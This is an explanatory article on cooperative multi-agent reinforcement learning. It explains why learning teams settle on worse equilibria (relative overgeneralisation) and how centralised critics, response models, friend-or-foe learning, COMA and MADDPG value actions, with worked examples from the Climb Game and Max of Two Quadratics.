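# Centralised critics that predict other agents' cooperative responses to escape local optima

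## Why learning teams settle for a worse outcome

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In a team, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and all of them are changing at once. Such teams often settle into a mediocre routine when a better one exists, because no agent gains reward by moving towards the better one alone. One family of remedies changes the critic, the component that estimates how good an action is. The changed critic values an agent's action by how its teammates would respond to it, rather than by what they do now, as an ordinary critic does. These critics are centralised, meaning that they take in every agent's actions during training.

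### Games, policies and critics

The setting is a cooperative, or shared-reward, game. At each step, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and these choices form a joint action. The team receives one reward, which depends on the joint action and the state of the environment, and the environment moves to a new state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the full formal version, in which each agent sees only part of the state and has to act on its own record of observations and actions. The simplest games have one state and last one step, so a list of the rewards for each joint action describes them completely. Both test games below are of this kind.

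A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Agent i's policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | s), gives the probability that it picks action aᵢ in situation s, and a₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' actions. The action value Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is the total reward the team can expect if it takes that joint action now and follows its current policies afterwards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ. In a one-step game, Q is the reward.

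*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) applied two terms from game theory, best response and equilibrium, to learning teams. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest value given the other agents' actions. An equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria of different value, and nothing in the definition favours the best one.

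Actor-critic methods split each agent's learning between two components. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of Q. In the basic version with one critic for the whole team, each round of training goes as follows:

1. Every agent samples an action from its policy. The team observes the reward r and the next situation s′, and the agents sample their next joint action a′.
2. The critic compares its old estimate Q(s, a) with r + γQ(s′, a′), which contains one step of real experience, and moves part of the way towards it.
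3. Each actor shifts its parameters in proportion to Q(s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s). The gradient term points in the direction that makes aᵢ more likely, so actions with high values gain probability at the expense of actions with low ones.

The agents usually learn under centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, they share information, and the critic may use every agent's actions and observations. Afterwards, each actor runs without the critic, using only its own observations. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) and MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) made centralised critics popular. Amato points out that these critics have a limit, because they use central information but estimate the value of the agents' current, separate policies.

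That limit matters because of the way the actor's update adds up over many samples. The partners' actions vary from one sample to the next. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, derived what the update amounts to for a single agent in a cooperative game. On average, its action aᵢ carries the weight

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do (an integral, if actions are continuous). An action is therefore worth its average over the partners' current behaviour. If the partners rarely do their half of an excellent joint action, the other half of it looks poor.

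Much of this literature calls the other learners "opponents" even when all agents earn the same reward, so the word usually refers to a teammate. *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses "opponent" throughout, including in a fully cooperative game.

### Two test games

Claus and Boutilier introduced what they called the climbing game, now usually the Climb Game. Two agents have three actions each. In the layout of Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agent 1 picks the column and agent 2 picks the row:

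| | agent 1: u1 | agent 1: u2 | agent 1: u3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **agent 2: u1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **agent 2: u2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **agent 2: u3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither agent can raise the reward by changing its action alone. At (u1, u1) the team earns 11. If agent 1 changes column or agent 2 changes row, the reward falls to −30 or 0, so this is an equilibrium, and the best one. At (u2, u2) the team earns 7. Agent 1 can only change that to −30 or 6, and agent 2 to −30 or 0, so this is also an equilibrium.

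The cell (u3, u3), with a reward of 5, is not an equilibrium, although it looks safe because the third row and the third column contain no penalties. Agent 2 can switch to u2 and raise the reward to 6, after which agent 1 can switch to u2 and raise it to 7. Neither agent can then improve the reward by switching alone. The only equilibria in pure actions (without randomising) are (u1, u1) and (u2, u2). Moving from 7 to 11 would require both agents to switch to u1 at the same step, and an agent that switches alone lowers the team's reward by 37 points.

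Max of Two Quadratics poses a similar problem with continuous actions. Each agent picks a number between −10 and 10, and the shared reward is the height of whichever of two hills is higher at that point. Wen and colleagues give the formula as

f₁ = 0.8 × [ −((a₁ + 5)/3)² − ((a₂ + 5)/3)² ]

f₂ = 1.0 × [ −((a₁ − 5)/1)² − ((a₂ − 5)/1)² ] + 10

r(a₁, a₂) = max(f₁, f₂).

The first hill is broad and low, with a peak of 0 at (−5, −5), and the second is narrow and high, with a peak of 10 at (5, 5). The two peaks are the only pure equilibria, because the best response to any action of the partner is either −5 or 5. Wei and colleagues had used the game a year earlier, but the parameters they printed have sign errors that would put both peaks at (5, −5).

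Wen and colleagues start the agents at (0, 0), where the reward is about −4.4 and its gradient points towards the low peak. The low peak determines the gradient over roughly four fifths of the square. Along the straight line from the start to the high peak, the reward falls to about −8.6 near (2, 2) before climbing to 10.

### Relative overgeneralisation

Claus and Boutilier described the effect before it had a name. They ran a simple form of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, on repeated games, including a penalty game, again with three actions each. Two opposite corners of the game's payoff table give 10, the other two give a penalty, the centre gives 2, and the remaining cells give 0. If the penalty is −100 and the partner is still exploring at random, the first and third actions earn −30 on average and the middle one earns about 0.7. Each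 agent therefore drops the two actions that could have led to 10. Once both play the middle action, either agent would earn 0 by switching alone, so the pair stays at 2.

In the climbing game, the agents took a longer route. They first drifted to (u3, u3), because u3 is the only action with a positive average payoff against a partner who acts at random (3.7 for agent 1 and 1.7 for agent 2, compared with −6.3 for u1). Agent 2 then discovered u2, agent 1 followed after a delay, and both stayed at (u2, u2). This is the path the table predicts.

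Claus and Boutilier also compared these agents with better-informed ones, which saw the partner's actions and learned a separate value for every joint action. In a simple coordination game, the extra information brought only a slight gain because of how the agents used it. An informed agent could know that a certain joint action was excellent, but to choose its own action, it multiplied the joint values by its beliefs about how often the partner played each action and added up the results. This gave roughly the same number an uninformed agent would have learned directly. Claus and Boutilier proved that if exploration fades in the right way, the probability that play ends up at an equilibrium approaches one, but they did not establish which equilibrium it would be.

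The term "relative overgeneralisation" comes from work on cooperative coevolution, an optimisation method that splits a problem into parts and breeds a separate population of candidate solutions for each part. A candidate can't be scored alone, so the method scores it in combination with members of the other populations. Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, concluded that such algorithms in general do not find the best combination, but drift away from narrow, high peaks towards broad, lower ones. He used Max of Two Quadratics as one of his examples and listed relative overgeneralisation among the typical pathologies of these algorithms.

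The mechanism is easy to see in the idealised model behind this work, which has two infinitely large populations. Let A(i, j) be the reward when candidate i from the first population meets candidate j from the second, and y(j) the share of j in the second population. The fitness of i is Σ A(i, j) · y(j), and candidates with above-average fitness increase their share in the next generation. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, an unsigned extended abstract, describes the winners as jacks-of-all-trades, a term it credits to Wiegand. They do passably with an average partner, and they crowd out candidates that would have been excellent with the right one. This finding about breeding carries over directly to learning because the fitness formula is also the averaged action value from the actor's update, with population shares in place of probabilities.

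*Biasing Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors* (Panait, Luke and Wiegand, 2006) addresses this problem by biasing the search towards optimal partnerships, as its title indicates. Later papers on learning agents cite it as the source of Max of Two Quadratics. An earlier conference version, *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors* (Panait, Wiegand and Luke, 2003), tested the approach in three problem domains and concluded that it can help in some. A cleaner variant scores a candidate by its best result with any partner. According to the unsigned abstract, Panait proved that the idealised model then reaches the optimum, provided that the optimum is unique and selection is by tournament.

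By 2006 Panait and others were also studying the problem in reinforcement learning, with a learning algorithm for repeated one-state games. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, revised that algorithm heavily, extended it to games with many states, and gave the definition that Wei and colleagues repeated two years later. Relative overgeneralisation occurs when agents prefer a suboptimal equilibrium to the optimal one because each agent's part in the suboptimal one does better when matched with arbitrary actions of the others. Their example is a small game in which the numbers are easy to check. The table gives agent 1's view of it, and the game looks the same from the other side:

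| Agent 1's action | partner plays a | partner plays b | partner plays c | average | best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.3 | 7 |

Agents that judge each action by its average reward converge on (c, c) and earn 7, whereas judging by the best-case reward leads them to (a, a) and a reward of 10.

Wei and Luke add that the pathology needs at least three actions per agent, and they suspect that researchers overlooked it for so long because they often used very small test problems. To see why two actions are too few, suppose each agent has only a and b, that (a, a) is the better equilibrium, and that both agents find b better on average. Then R(b,a) + R(b,b) > R(a,a) + R(a,b) for the first agent, and R(a,b) + R(b,b) > R(a,a) + R(b,a) for the second. Adding the two inequalities cancels the mixed terms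 and leaves R(b,b) > R(a,a), which contradicts the assumption that (a, a) is better.

Wei and Luke treat relative overgeneralisation as a special case of action shadowing, a slightly more general concept. Lyu and colleagues use the related term "shadowed equilibrium" for a situation in which a good action has a low value because it depends on the partner's cooperation. The agent therefore seldom takes that action, so the partner never learns to cooperate.

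Neither test game quite fits the strict definition of relative overgeneralisation. In the Climb Game, agent 1's part in the suboptimal equilibrium, u2, averages −7.7 against a random partner, which is worse than the −6.3 of u1. Random play favours u3, and the team reaches (u2, u2) only by way of (u3, u3). The mismatch is larger in Max of Two Quadratics. Against a partner who picks uniformly from −10 to 10, action 5 (the high peak) earns about −3.9 on average and action −5 (the low peak) about −5.2, so averaging over arbitrary actions favours the high peak. Agents are pulled towards the low peak because their partner starts near 0 and stays in that region. To cover both games, relative overgeneralisation must be defined slightly more widely, as the preference for a worse joint outcome because its actions score better on average against the other agents' current or arbitrary actions.

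### Why more searching by each agent does not help

A single learner stuck at a local optimum has a fixed reward function, so it can find the better optimum by searching more widely. In a team, an agent's reward also depends on its partners' actions, and the better optimum can be missing from the reward as a function of the agent's own action. In Max of Two Quadratics, for example, when the partner's action is 0, agent 1's reward has a single smooth peak at action −5. The reward at action 5 is about −11.1, with no local peak there. Agent 1 could try every action between −10 and 10, measure each reward perfectly, and correctly conclude that −5 is best. Action 5 becomes the best response only when the partner's action rises above about 1.3.

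The Climb Game is hard because two learners split the choice between them. A single controller that chose both actions would have nine options and would take the one worth 11, and Lyu and colleagues confirm that a centralised controller always does so. Max of Two Quadratics is a less pure test of relative overgeneralisation because it also contains an ordinary local optimum. Even a single controller that followed the gradient from (0, 0) would end up on the low hill. When a paper reports that an algorithm reaches the high peak, some of that success may therefore come from a wider search of the joint actions.

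More exploration does not necessarily help either, because the agents all explore at once and each one's random actions affect the averages the others learn. In the Climb Game, the average payoff of −6.3 for u1 is what a fully random partner produces, so heavier exploration by both agents makes that estimate more reliable but no higher. Wei and Luke, citing Wiegand, say that relative overgeneralisation can draw players into local optima even when they choose their actions with a high degree of randomness. Wiegand's coevolutionary model can settle on a suboptimal outcome even with perfect information, infinite populations and no noise.

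Occasionally coordinating on u1 by chance is also not enough, because each agent benefits from playing u1 only if the other already plays it most of the time. Suppose agent 2 divides its time between u1 and u2. Agent 1 gains from playing u1 only if agent 2 plays it more than about 77 per cent of the time. Below that level, the −30 payoffs make u2 or u3 the better choice. The corresponding threshold for agent 2 is about 73 per cent.

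The proposed remedy is to average over the partners' predicted responses instead of their current behaviour. A response model predicts what they would do if the agent took the action it is considering. In the Climb Game, if agent 1 considers u1, agent 2's best response is also u1, so the action is valued at 11.

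## How the assumed response changes an action's value

Averaging over predicted responses leaves the values Q of the joint actions unchanged and alters only the weights they carry. In general form, the value of agent i's action is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ w(a₋ᵢ | s, aᵢ) · Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum again runs over everything the others might do, and the weights for each aᵢ add up to one. The new element is that w may depend on aᵢ, so the agent can pair each of its own actions with a different prediction about its partners. Wen and colleagues write out the actor's update with and without this dependence, and the two formulas are otherwise identical.

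### Five sets of weights

Many algorithms train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and the simplest option is to take the other agents' actions from it. Ma, Isele and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the actor then learns a best response to a mixture of old policies and exploration noise, so the quality of that response depends largely on how the agents explored. The buffer contains complete joint actions, which could show which partner actions tended to accompany each of the agent's own. The update loses this information because it keeps the partners' stored actions but replaces the agent's action with a new one from its current policy.

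Another option is to sample the other agents' actions from their current policies, which gives the ordinary average. The weights in this average are up to date, but like those from the buffer, they are the same for every action the agent considers.

The remaining three options depend on the agent's own action, so they are response models. The first is a trained model that takes the state and the agent's action and outputs a probability for each of the partners' actions. The second is a softmax over the critic's values, which gives each of the partners' actions a weight proportional to exp(Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)/τ), where the temperature τ is in the same units as the reward. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the action with the highest Q. The third is the best response, which puts all the weight on that action and is the limit of the softmax as τ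 approaches zero.

These options can overlap. For instance, Wen and colleagues train a conditional model, but they derive its target as a softmax over Q.

### The Climb Game, action by action

Take agent 2, which picks the row, and suppose that its critic has learned all nine rewards exactly. Its partner picks the column. The value of each of agent 2's actions then depends only on the weights:

| Assumed behaviour of the partner | u1 | u2 | u3 |
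| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| picks at random | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| always plays u3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| replay buffer, half of each of the above | −3.2 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| softmax response, temperature 30 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| softmax response, temperature 10 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| best response | 11 | 7 | 5 |

The first three rows use the same weights for every action. Against a random partner, u3 has the highest value. If the partner has settled on u3, as it tends to early in training, u2 becomes the best choice, which moves the team towards the equilibrium worth 7. A buffer that still holds a lot of random play delays the switch to u2. u1 is not the best choice in any of the three rows, and more accurate Q-values would not change this because they are already exact.

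If the partner best-responds, each action's value is the largest payoff in its row of the table, which is 11 for u1, 7 for u2 and 5 for u3. This ranking is the reverse of the one under a random partner. The same calculation for agent 1 gives 11, 7 and 6, so both agents prefer u1.

The softmax results depend heavily on the temperature. At a temperature of 10, the predicted response to u1 is u1 with probability 0.74, u3 with probability 0.25 and u2 with probability 0.01, so the penalty hardly affects u1's value. At about 28, u1's value falls below u2's. At 30, the probability of a u2 response to u1 is 0.13, and the penalty lowers u1's value by almost 4 points, which ranks it last. A temperature that works in one game can therefore fail in another with larger penalties, or in the same game with rescaled rewards.

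Wen and colleagues derive a different value together with their softmax response. It is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the partners' actions, rather than the weighted average. With a temperature τ included, this equals the weighted average plus τ times the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. An action therefore gets a larger bonus when the partner has several almost equally good replies to it. In the Climb Game, the replies to u3 earn 0, 0 and 5, so u3 gets the largest bonus. It overtakes u1 at a temperature of just under 13, where the weighted average still favours u1 by 6.6 to 2.1.

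How accurate a learned prediction must be depends on whether it takes agent 2's action into account. If the model ignores that action, gives u1 a probability p and splits the rest evenly between u2 and u3, then u1 is worth 26p − 15 and u3 is worth 2.5 − 2.5p, so u1 has the highest value only if p is above about 0.61. If the model does depend on agent 2's action and correctly predicts the best responses to u2 and u3, those actions are worth 7 and 5, and the predicted probability that the partner answers u1 with u1 must exceed about 0.85. A model that is accurate for familiar actions but uncertain about the response to u1 can therefore leave the agent choosing the same action as before.

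Assuming the best response also reduces how much exploration is needed. A few chance plays of (u1, u1) can be enough, whereas under the ordinary average they do little to raise the value of u1. Once the critic has learned that (u1, u1) is worth 11, it values u1 at 11 for each agent, whatever the other is currently doing. The agents still have to try the joint action, which happens about once in nine steps under random play here and much more rarely with many agents or actions.

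### Max of Two Quadratics

The contrast is just as large with continuous actions. If the partner stays at 0, action 5 earns −11.1 and action −5 earns −2.2, so the agent prefers the low hill. If the partner instead gives its best response, it matches either action, so 5 earns 10 and −5 earns 0. Ma and colleagues use a version of this game with axes one-tenth as long to explain the advantage of predicting a cooperative response.

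In this example, the new weights still leave a local optimum. With a best-responding partner, the value of an action a₁ is the larger of −0.8 × ((a₁ + 5)/3)² and 10 − (a₁ − 5)². Plotted against a₁, this value has a low peak at −5 and a high peak at 5, with a valley between them near 1.3. An agent that starts at 0 is on the slope of the low peak, so it will still end up at −5 if it only follows the gradient.

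But the response model has turned a coordination problem into a local optimum of the kind that single learners also face. Agent 1's reward has no high hill while the partner stays at 0. With the predicted response, the hill appears behind a shallow valley, where the value falls from −2.2 at the start to about −3.5 before it rises to 10. An agent that explores past 1.3 can find the way up alone.

### What a response means when all agents move at once

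Because the agents choose simultaneously, a partner's choice in a given state can't depend on agent i's action. The partners' current policies therefore give the correct weights for their actions in the coming step, and any response model that differs from those policies describes that step incorrectly.

The assumed response can be read as a forecast of what agent 2 would learn. If agent 1 kept playing u1 in the Climb Game, agent 2 would find that u1 earns 11 and its other actions −30 and 0, and would switch to u1 after some practice. Assuming the best response values agent 1's action at 11 before agent 2 has made that switch. Ma and colleagues similarly interpret the number of levels in their recursion, in which agents reason about one another's responses, as the number of steps the agent looks ahead in the ordinary learning process.

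*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) forecasts the other agents' responses more directly, by adding a term to each agent's update that accounts for that agent's effect on the others' next learning step. Wen and colleagues still class this method with those that treat the agents' actions as independent, because the forecast concerns the others' parameters, and the weights on their actions do not depend on the agent's own action.

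Predicting a partner's next gradient step and predicting its eventual best response can give opposite answers. Suppose that agent 1 moves to 5 in Max of Two Quadratics while its partner is still at 0. The partner's best response is 5, but its reward at 0 slopes up towards −5, so a small gradient step would take it the wrong way. The slope changes direction at about 0.37, and the reward falls by only about 0.3 on the way there. A partner that explores a little would therefore get past this point and climb to 5, but one that follows the exact gradient would not. The best-response prediction is accurate only if the partner can learn that response.

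It also assumes that agent 1 stays at 5 long enough for the partner to follow, although the team earns about −11 until then. The actor's update uses the partner's predicted response instead of the partner's current action, so agent 1 has no incentive to turn back. If the prediction is wrong, the agent can persist in a bad action for the same reason.

In a team where every agent uses best-response weights, neither has to wait for the other. Each agent looks for the action with the highest value after the best response, and with a shared reward,

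max over aᵢ of [ max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] = max over all joint actions of Q(s, a).

Each agent therefore looks for the best joint action and plays its own part in it. If only one joint action is best and the critics are accurate, the agents' separate choices produce that action without any of them observing the others. Ma and colleagues accordingly compare one level of their recursion to joint maximisation in cooperative games.

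This shortcut depends on the shared reward, because agent i uses its own Q to predict which actions are best for its partners. If the rewards differ, a realistic prediction has to use the partner's values. In one game from Ma and colleagues' paper, two agents choose numbers between −1 and 1, and agent 1 earns 100 times the product of the numbers while agent 2 loses the same amount. If agent 1 assumes agent 2 will act in its own interest, any action a₁ is worth −100|a₁|, so the best choice is 0. If it assumed agent 2 would help, it would value both −1 and 1 at 100, when a self-interested response makes them worth −100.

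### Assuming a friend, or counting past responses

The idea of assuming a helpful partner is older than multi-agent actor-critic methods. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, introduced a learning rule that treats the other player as either a friend or a foe. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a critical survey of the field, regard it as two algorithms for two classes of games. Both learn a Q-value for every joint action and differ in how they value the next state. In a two-player game, the rules are

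Friend: V₁(s) = max over a₁ and a₂ of Q₁(s, a₁, a₂)

Foe: V₁(s) = max over agent 1's policies of [ min over a₂ of the average Q₁ ].

When agents share a reward, the friend rule is the same as the best-response weighting. The foe rule puts the weight on the most harmful reply. In the Climb Game, the worst replies to agent 2's three actions earn −30, −30 and 0, so agent 2 would choose u3 under the foe rule. It makes the same choice when it averages over a random partner's actions.

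Littman's friend rule builds the assumption into the critic's target by replacing the second term of the basic target, r + γQ(s′, a′), with γ times the highest Q available in s′. In a game with many steps, the critic then estimates what the team would earn if everyone cooperated perfectly from the next step on, rather than what it would earn with its current policies. A method that predicts responses can thus use its weights in both the actor's update and the critic's target, although only the actor's update matters in one-step games like the Climb Game.

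The friend rule suits games in which some joint action gives every player its highest possible payoff. Shoham and colleagues object that this condition has to hold for the estimated Q-values at every stage of learning, and that natural examples are hard to find outside a few special cases. Games with a shared reward are one of those cases, so this objection matters little for teams. They also object that when several joint actions are equally good, the players need another way to choose the same one, and this problem does apply to teams.

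In *Reaching Pareto Optimality in Prisoner's Dilemma Using Conditional Joint Action Learning*, Banerjee and Sen (2005) instead estimated the response from experience. They thought Claus and Boutilier's informed agents gained so little because those agents assumed that the agents' actions are uncorrelated. For each of its own actions, their learner counts how often the partner played each action in the same round, and uses those frequencies as w. Their intuition was that each agent treats the simultaneous game as a sequential one in which it moves first.

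Such counts can contain useful information even if the agents choose independently in each round, because learning correlates their actions. As the agents' policies drift, certain pairs of actions become common in the same period, and the full history shows a pattern that no single round contains. Claus and Boutilier had mentioned in a footnote that such correlations often emerge without the agents being aware of them.

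Banerjee and Sen tested the idea on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the two players have separate payoffs. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defection is always the better reply, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The learners play at random for 400 rounds and then always choose the action with the higher estimated value:

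1. After the random phase, each action of the partner is about equally likely whatever the learner does. Cooperation is worth 1.5 and defection 3, so both players defect.
2. The more often they defect together, the more strongly defection predicts defection, and its value falls towards 1. The estimate for cooperation stays at 1.5 because nobody is cooperating.
3. At about round 1,000, defection drops below 1.5 and both players switch. Cooperation now predicts cooperation, its value rises towards 3, and they continue to cooperate.

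They proved that this happens whenever the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for cooperating alone add up to more than twice the payoff for mutual defection. If the payoff for mutual defection is 2 instead of 1, the condition fails and the players keep defecting. Too much exploration also prevents cooperation. When the players still tried a random action in 10 per cent of rounds, their occasional attempts to cooperate mostly met defection, and the value of cooperating fell.

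The result depends on both learners changing their behaviour at the same time, and it does not hold in the Climb Game. After a long random phase, u3 has the highest value for both agents, so both play it and earn 5. Its estimated value rises to 5, while the estimates for u1 and u2 stay below zero because neither agent tries them again. The agents stay at (u3, u3) and earn two points less than Claus and Boutilier's agents, which moved on to (u2, u2). The counts for u1 were collected while the partner chose at random, so they do not reflect what the partner would learn to do if u1 became common.

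## COMA and MADDPG: seeing the other agents' actions without predicting their responses

COMA and MADDPG, both published in 2017, train with centralised critics, so a well-trained critic for the Climb Game assigns the value 11 to (u1, u1). Both algorithms weight the partners' possible actions independently of the agent's own action, whereas a response model would make those weights depend on it. COMA takes the partners' actions from their current policies, and MADDPG takes them from a replay buffer.

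### COMA: one action varies and the others stay fixed

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA for teams with a shared reward. COMA mainly addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's action earned the reward. If five agents win a fight, all five receive the same reward, even if one of them did nothing. An older method, the difference reward, gives each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action. This requires an extra simulation for every agent, and someone has to choose the default action.

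COMA uses the critic for this purpose instead. It trains one critic Q(s, a) for the whole team and computes for each agent the advantage

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) · Q(s, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over agent i's own possible actions a′ᵢ, and hᵢ is its record of past observations and actions. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It estimates what the team would have earned on average if agent i had drawn its action again from its policy while all the others did exactly what they did. The term a₋ᵢ is the same on both sides of the minus sign.

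One full update goes as follows:

1. The agents play a small batch of episodes with their current policies and some random exploration.
2. For every step, the program computes a target for the critic from the rewards that followed. The target blends estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and takes the later values from an older copy of the critic, which keeps the targets steady.
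3. The critic moves towards these targets, starting from the last step of each episode.
4. For each agent, the program feeds the others' actions into the critic, which returns a value for every action agent i could have taken. The advantage follows from these values and the agent's policy.
5. Each actor shifts its parameters in proportion to Aᵢ · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), added up over all steps. The program then empties the buffer and collects new episodes.

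The layout in step 4 keeps the critic small. With five agents and ten actions each, a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000 outputs, while COMA's critic needs ten.

The Climb Game shows what the baseline does. Suppose that both agents still act at random and the critic is exact. Agent 2, which picks the row, then gets these advantages:

| Agent 1 actually plays | baseline | u1 | u2 | u3 |
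| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u1 | −6.3 | 17.3 | −23.7 | 6.3 |
| u2 | −7.7 | −22.3 | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| u3 | 3.7 | −3.7 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| **average** | | −2.9 | −2.2 | 5.1 |

When agent 1 plays u1, the update pushes agent 2 strongly towards u1. In the other two thirds of rounds it pushes agent 2 away from u1, and on average u3 gains the most. COMA's counterfactual changes only agent 2's action. To favour u1, the update would have to represent how agent 1 would respond once agent 2 had taken up u1, and the formula has no term for that response.

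Foerster and colleagues show that the baseline has no effect on the average gradient because it doesn't depend on aᵢ. If b is the baseline, its expected contribution is b · Σ πᵢ ∇ log πᵢ = b · ∇ Σ πᵢ, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. This leaves the ordinary gradient of the team's expected reward. They conclude that COMA converges to a local optimum, which may be good or poor, provided that the critic learns sufficiently faster than the actors and meets some technical conditions. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that the argument holds only if the agents observe the full state.

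The original COMA experiments used small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. Over 35 runs per method, COMA won 47 to 87 per cent of battles across the four scenarios. The better of two methods with decentralised critics, each of which receives only one agent's information, won 27 to 63 per cent. COMA also won 4 to 10 percentage points more often than a centralised method with an ordinary baseline, a comparison that isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline well. The comparison with decentralised critics mixes several changes, because COMA's critic also received the positions and health of units that the agents could not see.

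### MADDPG: current action, stored partners

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG. Each agent has its own critic, Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x typically contains all agents' observations, so that the method also works when agents have different or opposed rewards. The actors are deterministic, so agent i's policy μᵢ maps its observation oᵢ to a single action, usually a continuous one.

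"Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments", which introduced MADDPG, justifies the centralised critic on the grounds that the environment seems to change whenever the other agents learn, unless their actions are taken into account. Given the current state and all the agents' actions, the probabilities of the next state are the same whichever policies chose those actions. MADDPG can therefore train on old experience from a replay buffer.

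An update for agent i has these steps:

1. All agents act, with some noise for exploration, and the program stores x, the actions, the rewards and the next observations x′ in the buffer.
2. The program draws a random sample of stored steps and computes for each the target y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, μ₁′(o₁′), …, μ_N′(o_N′)). The primes on Q and μ mark slowly changing copies of the critic and the policies.
3. The critic reduces the squared difference between Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) and y, with all the actions as stored.
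4. For the actor, the program replaces agent i's stored action with its current choice μᵢ(oᵢ) and leaves the others' stored actions in place. It then shifts the actor's parameters along ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Qᵢ, where the second gradient is the slope of the critic with respect to agent i's own action.
5. The slow copies move a little towards the current networks.

The critic's target in step 2 is therefore computed as if the other agents follow roughly their current policies, while the actor in step 4 adapts to their past actions stored in the buffer.

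Step 4 also compares only neighbouring actions. In Max of Two Quadratics, suppose that the critic is exact and agent 1 currently plays 0. The low hill then determines the reward whatever the partner does, so the slope is always −0.89, towards the low peak, and no mixture of stored partner actions can move agent 1 towards the high peak. If agent 1 plays 2, the slope is +6 when the stored partner action is above about 1.9, and −1.24 otherwise. The average update therefore points towards the high peak if more than about 17 per cent of the sampled partner actions are above 1.9. That share depends on how the partner explored in the past, because MADDPG does not estimate how the partner would respond if agent 1 moved up.

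Lowe and colleagues do include a form of prediction for when an agent has no access to the others' policies. Agent i then trains a model of each other agent j by raising the probability it assigns to j's recent actions, with a small bonus for keeping the prediction spread out. These models replace the slow policy copies in the target. Each model's only input is agent j's observation, so its prediction is the same for every action agent i might consider. A model of j's response would also need aᵢ as an input, and the actor's update would have to use its prediction.

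In a test of this variant, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three coloured landmarks to approach. The speaker's model of the listener was fairly inaccurate, yet the pair succeeded as often as with the true policies. At least in this task, rough predictions of the other agent's actions seem to be good enough for computing the critic's target.

In the paper's clearest result, on the same task, the listener trained with MADDPG reached the right landmark 84 per cent of the time after 25,000 episodes. With DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. Several other standard methods also failed. Lowe and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a consistent learning signal, because a speaker that names the right colour still loses reward if the listener moves the wrong way.

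### Two kinds of critic with the same expected gradient

After these results, many researchers assumed that centralised critics improve cooperation. Lyu and colleagues pointed out that papers on centralised critics rarely tested their methods against decentralised versions. They compared a plain decentralised form, where each agent has a critic Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) that takes only that agent's history and action, with a plain centralised form, where one critic Q(h, a) takes all agents' histories and actions. They proved that once the critics have converged, both forms give each actor the same expected gradient.

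The proof has three steps:

1. A decentralised critic trains on returns that vary with the partners' histories and actions, which it does not receive. It can only learn their average, so it converges to the mean of Q(h, a) over everything the partners might have seen and done, given hᵢ and aᵢ.
2. With a centralised critic, the expected gradient is the average of Q(h, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) over all histories and actions. The second factor depends only on agent i's own history and action. It is therefore possible to average Q over the partners first, while holding hᵢ and aᵢ fixed.
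3. This inner average is exactly the value from the first step, so the two gradients are equal.

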